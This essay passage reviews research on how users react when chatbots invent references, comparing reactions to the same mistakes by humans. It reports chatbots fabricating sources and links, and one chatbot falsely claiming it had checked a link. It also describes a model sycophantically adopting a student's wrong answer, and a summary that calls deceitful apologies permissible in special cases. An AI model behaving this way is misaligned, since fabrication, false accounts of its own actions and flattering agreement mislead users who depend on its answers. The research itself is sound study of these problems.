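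*Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, proposes that a confident speaker stakes some reputation on what he says. This gives others a reason to believe him, and they punish him if he was wrong. In the experiments, people followed a confident adviser over an unconfident one, then trusted him less once the advice proved bad. An adviser they had followed for his competence lost less trust after the same failure. If this carries over to chatbots, a user who believed a wrong answer because of its assured tone should lose more trust in the chatbot than one who relied on its good record.

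But people do not always punish overconfidence. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task with a prize. Some read what the candidates said about their own performance in a practice round. Others watched videos of the candidates talking about their backgrounds, where only voice and posture conveyed confidence. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again. The researchers repeated the experiment with 201 people and a different task.

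| How the candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one before the scores | Chose the confident one after |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| By voice and posture | 69% | 67% |
| In words (repeat) | 59% | 36% |
| By voice and posture (repeat) | 69% | 66% |

The researchers' explanation is that a confident manner is deniable, because nobody can say exactly what someone claimed by speaking loudly. In a later experiment, the confident manner did hurt the candidate when they tied it clearly to a checkable claim.

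This may be part of the difference between the colleague and the chatbot. The colleague said that the sample was "rather small", a claim he could defend about almost any sample. The chatbot gave authors, a year, a volume and page numbers, and a reader can refute every one of them using the library catalogue. The parallel is loose, since a chatbot seldom says it is confident, but it has no posture or tone of voice to bluff with, and its falsehoods are often very exact.

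### A rival explanation

Confabulation may therefore be more annoying because of the errors themselves, whatever the user expected. If expectations are the cause, a user who has learned that chatbots invent references should mind the next invented one less. If the errors are the cause, she should mind it nearly as much, because she still cannot tell which references are invented.

One thing a chatbot may lack is the hesitation people often show when they are unsure. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, write that a language model is just as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. Suppose the colleague makes 100 statements. He states 80 firmly and gets 4 of them wrong. He begins the other 20 with "I think" and gets 8 wrong. The researcher can find 8 of his 12 mistakes by checking only the 20 hesitant statements. If a chatbot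 makes 12 mistakes in 100 statements and they all sound alike, she has to check about 67 statements to find 8.

Current models are not quite so uniform in tone. Some hedge more when they are wrong, although Sadi and colleagues found no hedge in most wrong answers. Some leading models now decline many questions they cannot answer, which is a useful kind of hesitation. Students quoted in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) complained that a model's confidence could mislead them, but also that it sometimes contradicted itself and apologised. Such hesitation helps only if it coincides with the mistakes. There is no measure of frustration in either the students' complaints or the witness experiments, so it is plausible but unproven that an even tone leads to frustration.

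### Errors in unexpected places

People usually make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Schneier and Sanders note that someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns, which is why casinos rotate dealers and hospital staff count surgical instruments. Schneier and Sanders think a language model's mistakes come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around topics, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

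Schneier and Sanders's essay gave no data, and its example already looks dated, since the chatbots that Full Fact tested in 2026 answered many everyday questions reliably. Errors also cluster. In the coding part of *HalluHard* (2026), a test of confabulation over several turns of conversation, models made the fewest errors in Python, a very widely used language, perhaps because they err more on niche subjects. Sadi and colleagues cite an analysis of 369,837 real queries in which confabulation was more common when questions left out information or had deeply nested clauses.

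A chatbot's errors cluster where users don't think to look. A researcher may know that her colleague is weak on sleep research, but she can't see how often an article appears in a model's training text. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that people are sometimes unpredictable in similar ways. Small changes in a question can change people's answers in opinion polls, just as they can change a model's answer.

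Schneier and Sanders blame this strangeness for much of the friction in using AI, though this is their judgement rather than a measured result. An unpredictable mistake is harder to guard against, but a user might find it funny or interesting rather than frustrating.

### Corrections that do not last

When a researcher tells a colleague that he has misremembered a study, she can expect him to remember the correction, if only out of embarrassment. A chatbot may not retain it beyond the conversation. Some products keep notes about a user between conversations, but a correction does not normally change the model itself, which can give the same false answer to the next person who asks.

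A correction can fail within a single conversation too. Some of the students reported that a model got stuck and that prompting it again did not produce the right answer. One described the opposite problem, in which the model adopted the student's own wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". If a chatbot accepts bad corrections as well as good ones, its agreement is very weak evidence that the user is right.

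It is not clear how often current models behave like this. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5, now an older model, repeated only 16 of 299 incorrect references (about 5%) later in the conversation. But the follow-up questions came from another language model asked to keep the conversation going naturally, so this measures how often errors carry over, not whether GPT-5 repeats them after being corrected.

Failed corrections are still a more plausible cause of frustration in the strict sense than an even tone, because they repeatedly block the user's goal. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating conversations with chatbots, uses labels that fit this distinction. It applies "user confusion" when a chatbot invents something about the user and the user objects, and reserves "user frustration" for cases such as a chatbot that keeps returning to the same points while the user shows impatience. This is only how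 the researchers chose to sort conversations, but they evidently considered going in circles more frustrating.

### Nobody to hold to account

If the colleague's bluff does harm, the researcher can confront him, tell others or stop asking him. A chatbot has no standing in the office to lose, and she can't count on it to feel embarrassed. Its maker can lose her as a customer, but that is a remote penalty for one false reference. In Vullioud and colleagues' terms, the chatbot shows signs of commitment without facing the penalty that makes such signs worth believing. This is true of better models too, because it doesn't depend on how often they are wrong.

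It is hard to say how a chatbot's falsehood affects a user's feelings. Frankfurt suggested that people tolerate bullshit because they don't take it as a personal affront. A chatbot's falsehood is even less of an affront, so if he is right, people should tolerate it more easily. Having nobody to blame could also reduce anger without reducing frustration. Vullioud and colleagues measured trust in human advisers, so their results do not show which of these happens with a chatbot.

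### The work of checking

The researcher lost half an hour to the invented article, which may be the simplest reason for her frustration. Invented sources seem to bother other people too. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about hallucination in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* concerned incorrect or non-existent sources. Invented sources take especially long to check, because she can stop looking for a real article once she finds it, but can never be quite sure she has looked everywhere for one that doesn't exist.

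Current models make fewer errors, and those that search the web can supply links, which make checking quicker. But a user still has to open the links, and the rarer errors become, the more correct answers she must check to find one. She can also run a quick first test on a chatbot that would soon annoy a colleague. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers. If she asks where an article was published and the chatbot names a different journal each time, she can give up on the article after a minute.

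Being kept from a goal and losing time fit the definition of frustration better than a chatbot's even tone or lack of accountability does. But a person can cause the same loss. A user who spends half an hour looking for a reference that a chatbot invented would have lost the same half hour if a colleague had invented it, so a fair test has to give people the same mistake from both sources.

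## Is a machine's mistake judged more harshly than the same mistake by a person?

After seeing a mistake, people often give up on a machine more readily than on a person, but several experiments have found no such difference. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a person. The algorithm can be anything from a simple formula to a language model. Most of the experiments used statistical models or fictional decision software rather than chatbots, and they measured trust, choice or blame more often than feelings.

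### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real former students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details.

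One group of participants made 15 forecasts and learned after each how the student had really done. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts alongside the real results. A third made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, with a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Afterwards they rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

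The choices in this table come from Collins, in *An example data analysis*, who reran the analysis on the original data.

| What people had seen | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 2.66 |

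Nearly two thirds of the people who had not seen how the model performed bet on it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes barely changed people's choices. Yet the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

Neither was very good. The model came within 5 percentiles of the truth less than 20% of the time, so the people who watched it saw it miss repeatedly. That is quite different from using a chatbot that answers most questions correctly and then invents a reference.

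The other studies gave similar results. In one, 206 people saw both sets of forecasts and worked under one of three payment rules. They bet on the model least when the rule was generous, apparently because an easy target made them more confident in themselves. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, asked participants instead to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. The model's errors were about half the size of the participants' own, but people who had seen its forecasts were still less likely to choose it.

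Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

### Higher hopes for the model

In four of the five studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own. People have reasons to go easy on themselves that don't apply to a colleague, so the other study best matches the case of the researcher and her colleague. Its 354 participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study.

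People who saw only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.86, which was 0.44 points lower than the 3.30 among people who saw nothing. For the stranger, the difference was 0.32 points (2.79 compared with 3.11). In the first study, confidence had fallen by 0.55 points for the model and by only 0.23 for the participants themselves. The last study was also the only one in which seeing the human's mistakes significantly lowered confidence in the human. Some of the leniency in the other studies may therefore have been leniency towards oneself. Even in the last study, however, seeing the stranger's mistakes did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose the stranger.

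People may also have marked the model down further because they had expected more of it. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The model actually placed 6, and people placed 2. People who had watched the model estimated its score at 15, and people who had only made their own forecasts estimated their own at 8. Both estimates were about half of what people without any experience expected, but that meant a drop of 15 states for the model and 9 for themselves.

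The expectancy-violation explanation predicts this, since it says that people react to the gap between the performance they expected and the performance they got. But a result from the smaller airline study fits less well. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked how the model had performed compared with expectations, people who had seen its forecasts gave an average answer very close to the midpoint between "much worse" and "much better". They had lost some confidence in the model, but on average they did not report that it had performed worse than expected. Perhaps they had forgotten how much they had expected of it.

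Wanting a perfect forecast does not fully explain the aversion either. In the larger airline study, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If only the human will do better next time, the same mistake is a stronger reason to expect future errors from the model. People could reason this way without expecting machines to be perfect, and the reasoning could easily apply to a chatbot that repeats an error after a correction. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only to explore the question, so the results cannot show that such beliefs cause the aversion.

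### The same mistake from both

The participants in these studies did not see the model and the human make identical mistakes. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which they did. People made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as how long surgery would take, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good at first, and then everyone received the same bad advice at the same point. After that, the people advised by a computer reduced their use of the advice more than those advised by a person.

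Renier and colleagues also measured feelings. They recruited 880 people to read about John, whose job or mortgage application a decision maker had wrongly rejected, and used the answers of 709 in their main analysis. Some participants read that a human had made the mistake, others that an algorithm had. On five-point scales, participants found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable (2.59 against 2.81) and reported more negative feelings about the consequences (3.21 against 3.04). But they blamed the algorithm less than the human (3.38 against 3.81), and also forgave it less (2.47 against 2.75). Renier and colleagues explain that people reserve both blame and forgiveness for other people.

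More bad feeling and less blame would roughly fit the idea that a machine's mistake causes more frustration and less anger, but the evidence for frustration is weak. The questionnaire covered sadness, anger, fear and disgust, and the researchers averaged the answers, so we can't tell whether anger rose or fell. The difference in feelings was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it became marginal when the researchers controlled for people's use of technology and enthusiasm for it. The participants were also judging a stranger's misfortune, while the researcher with the invented reference has lost her own time.

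The gap was much larger when Renier and colleagues asked what should happen next. Support for no longer using the algorithm averaged 3.38, compared with 2.44 for firing the human. But firing is a harsher penalty because it takes away someone's livelihood. People might well stop asking a colleague for references without wanting him to lose his job.

Some participants also read that the algorithm performed as well as humans, and others that it performed better. Renier and colleagues expected people to judge the algorithm described as better more harshly, but acceptance and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the two groups. This result counts against the simplest version of the expectations explanation, although one sentence in a story may do little to change what people expect of machines.

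### Being the usual choice

People could also judge algorithms harshly because algorithms are usually the newcomers. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler tested this idea in two studies with 1,199 people (*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, 2025). In one, a college tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on finding the 30 applicants out of 100 who were unlikely to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of them. In the other, a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

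The researchers also varied which method was the usual one, describing it as ten years old, used by 85% of the field and essential to the system. Participants then said whether a human or an algorithm should do the job in future. The table gives the share who still recommended the kind of decision maker that had just made the mistakes.

| Task | Usual method | Recommended the human who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
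|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When the human was the usual choice, people were far more willing to keep the human, but when the algorithm was the usual choice, that preference disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. Much of the apparent dislike of algorithms seems to be a dislike of replacing something familiar with something that has just failed a test.

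People judged the algorithm's mistakes as more serious even when it was the usual choice. In the admissions study, the gap on a six-point scale combining seriousness and concern was 0.78 points when the human was the usual choice and 0.31 when the algorithm was. The gap narrowed mostly because people rated the human's mistakes more harshly (4.60 instead of 4.23), while their ratings of the algorithm's mistakes hardly changed (4.91 instead of 5.01). If the same happens as chatbots become the ordinary way to look things up, chatbots' mistakes might bother people about as much as they do now, and a colleague's mistakes might bother them more.

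### Experiments that find no double standard

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2024), gave people a simulated medical X-ray task and a helper described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The helper's support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust fell after the failures and recovered afterwards, and forgiveness did not differ between the three helpers. People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least.

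The result agrees with earlier experiments by Rieger and colleagues on loans, X-rays and a chemical plant. The group began with a new real-life use of AI and found no perfect automation schema. They then moved to the kind of task most likely to prove them wrong, one much like the task in which earlier researchers had found the schema.

The ranking of expert, AI and novice may partly explain the disagreement with Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants were amateurs at judging business school applicants. Before seeing any forecasts, they had more confidence in the model than in the human, so their confidence in the model could fall further.

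In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska measured emotions that are closer to frustration than trust is. They asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares after advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert. Some imagined following advice that turned out to be wrong, such as waiting to buy tickets whose price then rose.

The researchers predicted that people would feel more regret after an expert's bad advice, because they would blame themselves for trusting a fallible person. They predicted more disappointment after an algorithm's bad advice, because people expect algorithms to be precise. Neither difference was significant. Overall, people were more willing to consult the expert again, but following wrong advice did not put them off the algorithm any more than it put them off the expert.

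This is one of the most direct tests of the expectations explanation, and the result went against that explanation. But the test was weak. The disappointment score combined just two items, about whether outside factors had caused the bad outcome, and people's answers to the two were not very consistent. A person can also be very disappointed in an adviser without thinking much about outside factors. The study could easily have missed a real difference.

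In some older experiments, people even favoured the machine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites studies by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people worked on logic problems. They agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", a program designed to reason like a specialist, than when the same argument came from a human. They still preferred the program's output after seeing it err.

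### Blatant mistakes

The kind of mistake may matter more than who makes it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. In two of their four experiments, people had help from a predictive model on a numerical task or from a language model on a reasoning task. They avoided the machine more after a blatant mistake than after an equally wrong but less obvious one. They similarly avoided another person who made the blatant mistake.

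People might therefore hold machines and humans to the same standard and still abandon machines more often. Language models occasionally make mistakes that hardly any adult would make. If machines make more blatant mistakes than colleagues do, people will have more reasons to give up on them. Müller-Trede and colleagues also repeated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and their results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study.

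An invented reference is an awkward case because it looks like any other when the researcher first reads it. Once she has searched the catalogue and the journal's website, she can see without special expertise that something is badly wrong. If what matters is how blatant a mistake is, she should be just as hard on a colleague who made up an article, though her own colleague's bluff was much harder to spot.

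### Advisers that apologise

People usually expect some sort of apology from a colleague who has wasted their time, and chatbots often apologise too. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 paper of the same name in the journal *AI and Society*, describes two experiments on how well such apologies work. People estimated weights, which is an objective task, or scored attractiveness, which is a subjective one. An AI or a human expert advised them accurately at first and then made a large error. The adviser then did one of four things:

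- said nothing
- apologised without an explanation
- apologised and blamed its own limits, for example by saying that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image
- apologised and blamed an outside cause, for example by saying that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images

The researchers measured confidence in the advice and also reliance, using the "weight of advice". This is usually defined as the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves after hearing it:

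weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg from an adviser and settles on 76 kg. She has moved 6 of the 10 kg towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.6. According to OwnYourAI, the weight of advice fell by an average of 0.45 when an AI erred and apologised, and by 0.34 when a human expert did. If hers fell by the same amounts, the same guess and advice would now lead her to settle on 71.5 kg with the AI and 72.6 kg with the expert. Either adviser would lose most of its influence, and the difference between them is small by comparison.

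People relied less on the AI, but their loss of confidence in its advice did not differ significantly from their loss of confidence in the expert's. This is a good reason not to treat reliance as a measure of what people feel.

Reliance on the AI fell further in the objective task than in the subjective one, which fits the idea that people expect machines to be good at facts and figures. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the objective task, blaming an outside cause restored more reliance than blaming the AI's own limits, and this excuse worked better for the AI than for the human expert. The suggested reason is that people think an AI's competence is fixed. If so, an AI's admission of a limitation gives people reason to expect the same error again, while an outside cause such as faulty information might not recur.

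But a chatbot that invents a reference often can't truthfully blame an outside cause. If it made up the article without consulting any source, there was no faulty source to blame. According to the summary, a "deceitful" apology might be permissible in special cases, such as keeping the user of a navigation aid calm in a high-stakes situation. Such an apology is hard to justify from a chatbot whose user needs to know whether to trust the next reference.

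*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies by researchers at the University at Albany and IBM, included fabrications among the chatbot's errors. In the experiment, 162 people saw errors that were each followed by an apology and a corrected answer. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error. The study had no human adviser for comparison, and participants chose between apologies rather than saying how they felt about the errors.

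### Who gets the blame

When a company's software fails, customers can also be angry with the company. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports research finding that people are more forgiving of failed marketing algorithms than of humans. This can coexist with algorithm aversion, because the customers were reacting to the brand, while the participants in the forecasting studies were deciding whether to use the model again. A customer could forgive the company and still not want its algorithm to make the next decision.

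The paper behind that report, *When Algorithms Fail*, cites earlier research finding that customers feel angry and want revenge if they think a company was responsible for harm it could have prevented. An algorithm's mistake may look more like an accident than a person's does. Renier and colleagues cite a similar finding that people hold organisations less accountable for a failure when they hear it was technological rather than human.

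The research on marketing failures also found that consumers judged the brand more harshly when the algorithm could learn, or when the task was subjective or interactive. Chatbots learn from data and hold conversations, so they may not benefit much from the leniency that people show to simpler software. Consumers reacted less negatively when told that technology supervised the algorithm, but the researchers advised companies not to publicise human supervision. Perhaps mentioning a human supervisor gives people someone to blame.

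Bad news can provoke blame even when nobody has made a mistake. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* that customers who don't get what they wanted protect their self-worth by blaming the decision maker, whether a person or an algorithm. But good news pleases them more when it comes from a person. A customer might therefore prefer a company with human staff even if refusals from a person and from a machine annoy her equally.

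These findings concern brands and decisions, and an invented reference differs from both. It is not a judgement of the researcher, so her self-worth is not at stake in the same way. But she could still be angry with the chatbot's maker if she thinks the company knew about the problem and could have fixed it.

### When people prefer the machine, and what reduces aversion

People can be averse to algorithms even before seeing one make a mistake. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2025) describe a softer form of aversion, in which people prefer a human forecaster or decision maker without clear evidence about whether the human or the algorithm performs better. According to Stachowicz and Idzikowska, the causes Sunstein and Gaffe identify include a wish to stay in control, a dislike of being judged by an algorithm, and a belief that human experts know things no algorithm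 does.

A user with a low opinion of chatbots might find a chatbot's falsehood especially annoying because it confirms what she already thought. But if the annoyance comes from broken expectations, she should be less annoyed, because the mistake surprises her less. An experiment that compares only average reactions to humans and machines cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

People also often prefer the machine, a tendency Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation. Even in the main evidence for aversion, 65% of the people who had seen no forecasts bet on the model. These experiments suggest that people are most inclined to choose a machine when they have not watched it fail and when the task seems to suit a machine. They also favour machines that are already the normal way of doing the job. They tend to prefer a human when that human is a recognised expert, or when they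 have just seen the machine make an obvious mistake.

Giving people some control can help. In later forecasting experiments, people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even only slightly. This works for numbers because a small change can improve a forecast that is slightly wrong, but no small change can fix a reference to an article that does not exist.

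Knowing more about the task may also help. In the first experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues, participants avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but less so if the researchers had boosted their expertise. Perhaps experts can also see what the algorithm gets right. With a chatbot, however, users who know more about the subject could also notice more mistakes.

### Trust, choice and frustration

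The experiments differ in what participants had at stake and what the researchers asked them. The table shows these differences for the main comparisons between humans and machines.

| Study | What participants did | What the researchers measured | Harsher on the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Bet on forecasts | Choice and confidence | Yes |
| Renier and colleagues | Read about a stranger's rejection | Feelings, blame and intentions | More bad feeling, less blame |
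| Tariq and colleagues | Read about a failed test | Seriousness, concern and recommendations | Yes, but less so when the machine was the usual choice |
| Rieger and colleagues | Worked with a helper | Trust and reliance | No |
| Stachowicz and Idzikowska | Imagined a bad purchase | Regret, disappointment and willingness to ask again | No |
| Müller-Trede and colleagues | Worked on estimates and reasoning | Reliance | Much the same after a blatant mistake |
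| OwnYourAI | Made estimates with advice | Reliance and confidence | In reliance but not in confidence |

None of these experiments measured frustration. The clearest evidence of a double standard is in what people choose to use or recommend, and someone may switch forecasting methods without feeling much about it.

None of these studies attributed the same invented reference to both a chatbot and a person. The experiment with a language model by Müller-Trede and colleagues comes closest, because people saw a person and a machine make the same mistake, but the mistake was in reasoning. To test frustration directly, an experimenter could give everyone a reference to the same non-existent article, tell half that it came from a chatbot and half that it came from a colleague, and ask how frustrated they were after searching for it for half an hour.

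## How do users react when they catch a chatbot in a falsehood?

In everyday use, many people who catch a chatbot in a falsehood check the answer elsewhere and carry on. Some argue with the chatbot, and a few get angry with it. Interviews, chat logs and app reviews show how people react when a chatbot's mistake affects them, but not how they would have reacted to the same mistake from a colleague.

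*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a survey of 61 people who use AI in medical work. Asked how they deal with hallucinations, 51 said they compare the answer with other sources, and 12 said they consult a colleague or expert. Eleven ignore the wrong output, and 11 had stopped using the tool. Only one reported telling the model about its mistake, perhaps because respondents had to think of that answer themselves.

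### How often people complain

Some users complain in app reviews. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, looked for complaints about false or nonsensical output in about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps. Keyword searches narrowed these to about 350,000 reviews that mentioned AI, then to about 20,000 that also contained phrases such as "made up" or "bot is lying". An algorithm selected 1,000 strong candidates, and two researchers confirmed 350 of them as genuine complaints.

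The researchers put the prevalence at 1.75%, or 350 of the 20,000 flagged reviews. This is a minimum, because only 1,000 of the flagged reviews were read. If the other 19,000 contained complaints at the same rate, there would be 7,000 in total, still only about one in 430 of all the reviews.

Of the confirmed complaints, 38% were about incorrect facts, 25% about nonsense or irrelevance, and 15% about inventions. One reviewer's recipe app made up a spice called "solar-salt". The complaints were more negative in tone than other reviews, but this is weak evidence of how annoyed users were, because the algorithm used to find possible complaints favoured negative language and low star ratings.

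Falsehoods are much more common than public complaints about them. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 answers from real conversations with 25 models and found hallucinations in 251 (31%). Of these, 157 conflicted with the facts, and most of the rest conflicted with what the user had written. This rate is not directly comparable to the rate of complaints in reviews, because a review covers a whole app rather than one answer. Some users also don't notice hallucinations. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of participants said they had encountered one, and 14% were not sure.

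People also complain about many other things. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Promises of Developing Generative AI Apps*, used a language model to sort the topics in 676,066 reviews of 173 apps. The ten most common topics included content quality, AI performance and censorship. One ChatGPT user's only complaint was that the chatbot soon forgot instructions. A user of a photo app found it "really annoying" that five attempts all showed a dark-skinned friend as white.

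Ratings in reviews about content quality fell over time, which AlMulla and colleagues attribute to rising expectations. If they are right, users may become more demanding as chatbots improve, even after learning that chatbots make mistakes. But different people may have written the later reviews.

Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* made 152 comments about their experiences with hallucination, and only about four expressed an emotional reaction. One called hallucination "very frustrating", and another found it "disappointing and quite creepy". The question was about the kinds of hallucination they had encountered, so other students may have been just as frustrated without saying so.

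### An error or an alien

Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior*, interviewed twenty people who had used ChatGPT 3.5 and experienced "nonsensical hallucinations", meaning unpredictable and meaningless responses to a request. The researchers asked how participants made sense of these responses, and some found them close to creepy.

Participants with a computer science background, or who had used language models consistently, thought the program had made an error, while novices thought it was acting on its own. To the novices, ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, but now it seemed like either an unfamiliar "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile to humankind. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the difference: experienced users went back to seeing a machine and carried on,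 but novices had no mental model that fit what had happened.

This fits the idea that a user's mental model shapes the reaction, since similar nonsense unsettled some people but not others. It fits the perfect automation schema less well, because the novices began to doubt that the machine was just a machine rather than concluding that it was broken.

The study was small, and the experienced users may have differed from the novices in other ways. Nonsense is also easier to spot than an invented reference. A novice may not doubt the reference until she looks for it in the library catalogue, and by then she may be more frustrated than unsettled.

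### Arguing with a chatbot

Chat logs show what people type when they decide to object. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, studied objections in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal narrowed the collection to 97,729 English conversations and searched for users who challenged an answer and were still unhappy after the chatbot's next reply. The search produced 24 conversations, and the thesis analyses six of them in detail. These users did four main things:

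- contradicted the chatbot, sometimes without giving the right answer
- asked for something they already knew, apparently as a test
- suggested a reason for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it
- complained directly to the chatbot

The thesis takes its title from a conversation about an Acer laptop. The user asked for a link to the manufacturer's driver page, and the chatbot gave one that led to a message that the page could not be found. The user reported this and added mildly, "I think that link is wrong".

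The chatbot apologised and gave what it called the correct link, which didn't work either. The user now said flatly that it was wrong again and asked for the page on Acer's Japanese website. The chatbot apologised again and gave a third dead link. The user gave up and wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister". The chatbot apologised once more and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked any link.

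The complaint is a clear example of expectancy violation, because the user describes both the help they expected and the extra work they got. The user also calls the chatbot both "robot" and "mister". Erdal coins the word "socioinstrument" for something people treat both as a faulty tool and as someone who owes them an explanation. The user continued the conversation for another 30 turns, on other topics.

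Other users hardly seemed to mind. One wanted a paragraph about a Canadian court case in which a patient won the right to stop treatment. After the chatbot gave several false accounts of the case, the user pasted in about 175 words of correct information, eventually got a usable paragraph and thanked the chatbot. Eleven hours later, the user returned to the conversation, which already contained the correct facts. Another user wanted a passage by the ancient Greek writer Pausanias, tested the chatbot on a text that was available online, and left without comment when it failed.

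The sharpest moral criticism came from someone who wanted to install the programming language Python on a locked iPad. The user had begun the conversation by pasting in instructions for the chatbot to make up any answers it didn't know. After the chatbot gave several useless links, the user asked whether it had made up the websites. It replied that the links were fake and apologised for misleading the user, who wrote "Dick move dude" and left. The apparent confession gave the user a culprit to be angry with, rather than just a faulty tool to be frustrated with.

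Anger doesn't necessarily stop people from using a chatbot. Erdal cites an interview in which Kim Kardashian, who was studying law, said she often asked ChatGPT for legal advice, failed tests because of its answers, and yelled at it afterwards.

### Challenge, apology and fresh error

The laptop user's conversation followed the same cycle as others in the thesis. The user objects, the chatbot apologises, and its next answer is also wrong.

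The cycle arises because a model produces likely text, and an apology with a new answer is very likely to follow an objection. But the objection does not give the model the missing fact. If a model has no record of someone's birthday and the user rejects its first guess, 364 possible dates remain.

Questioning a chatbot's answer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly answered that 9791 is not a prime number. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and gave the right answer. When they asked a second time, it apologised again and went back to the wrong one.

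This makes an apology a poor sign that the original answer was wrong. In a made-up example, a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user replies "Are you sure?" each time. The chatbot backs down and apologises for 18 of the 20 wrong answers, but also for 24 of the 80 right ones. Since 24 of its 42 apologies are for correct answers, a user who knew only that the chatbot had apologised would do better to keep the original answer.

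GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are now obsolete. A chatbot that searches the web can respond to an objection with a new search rather than another guess, and dead links should be less common. But false answers still occur. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations appeared in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

### Which apology people prefer

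*Who’s Sorry Now* tested apologies in a situation very like the researcher's. A fictional user called Alice asks a chatbot for a reference on mindfulness, looks it up and finds that it does not exist. Participants also saw a chatbot give a reservation time in the wrong time zone, and another suggest nursing or teaching to a woman who was interested in engineering. For the invented reference, the three apologies were:

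- rote: a bare "I'm sorry"
- explanatory: an apology adding that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time
- empathic: an apology adding that inaccurate citations can cause frustration, waste time and raise doubts about academic honesty

Each apology for the reference came with a real article as a replacement. The 162 participants compared the apologies two at a time. They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each mistake would make them angry and that they would not use the chatbot again. The last column of the table shows the average of those two ratings.

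| Mistake | Most popular apology | Clear favourite? | Anger and unwillingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased career advice | Empathic | Yes | 3.27 |
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory | Yes | 3.43 |
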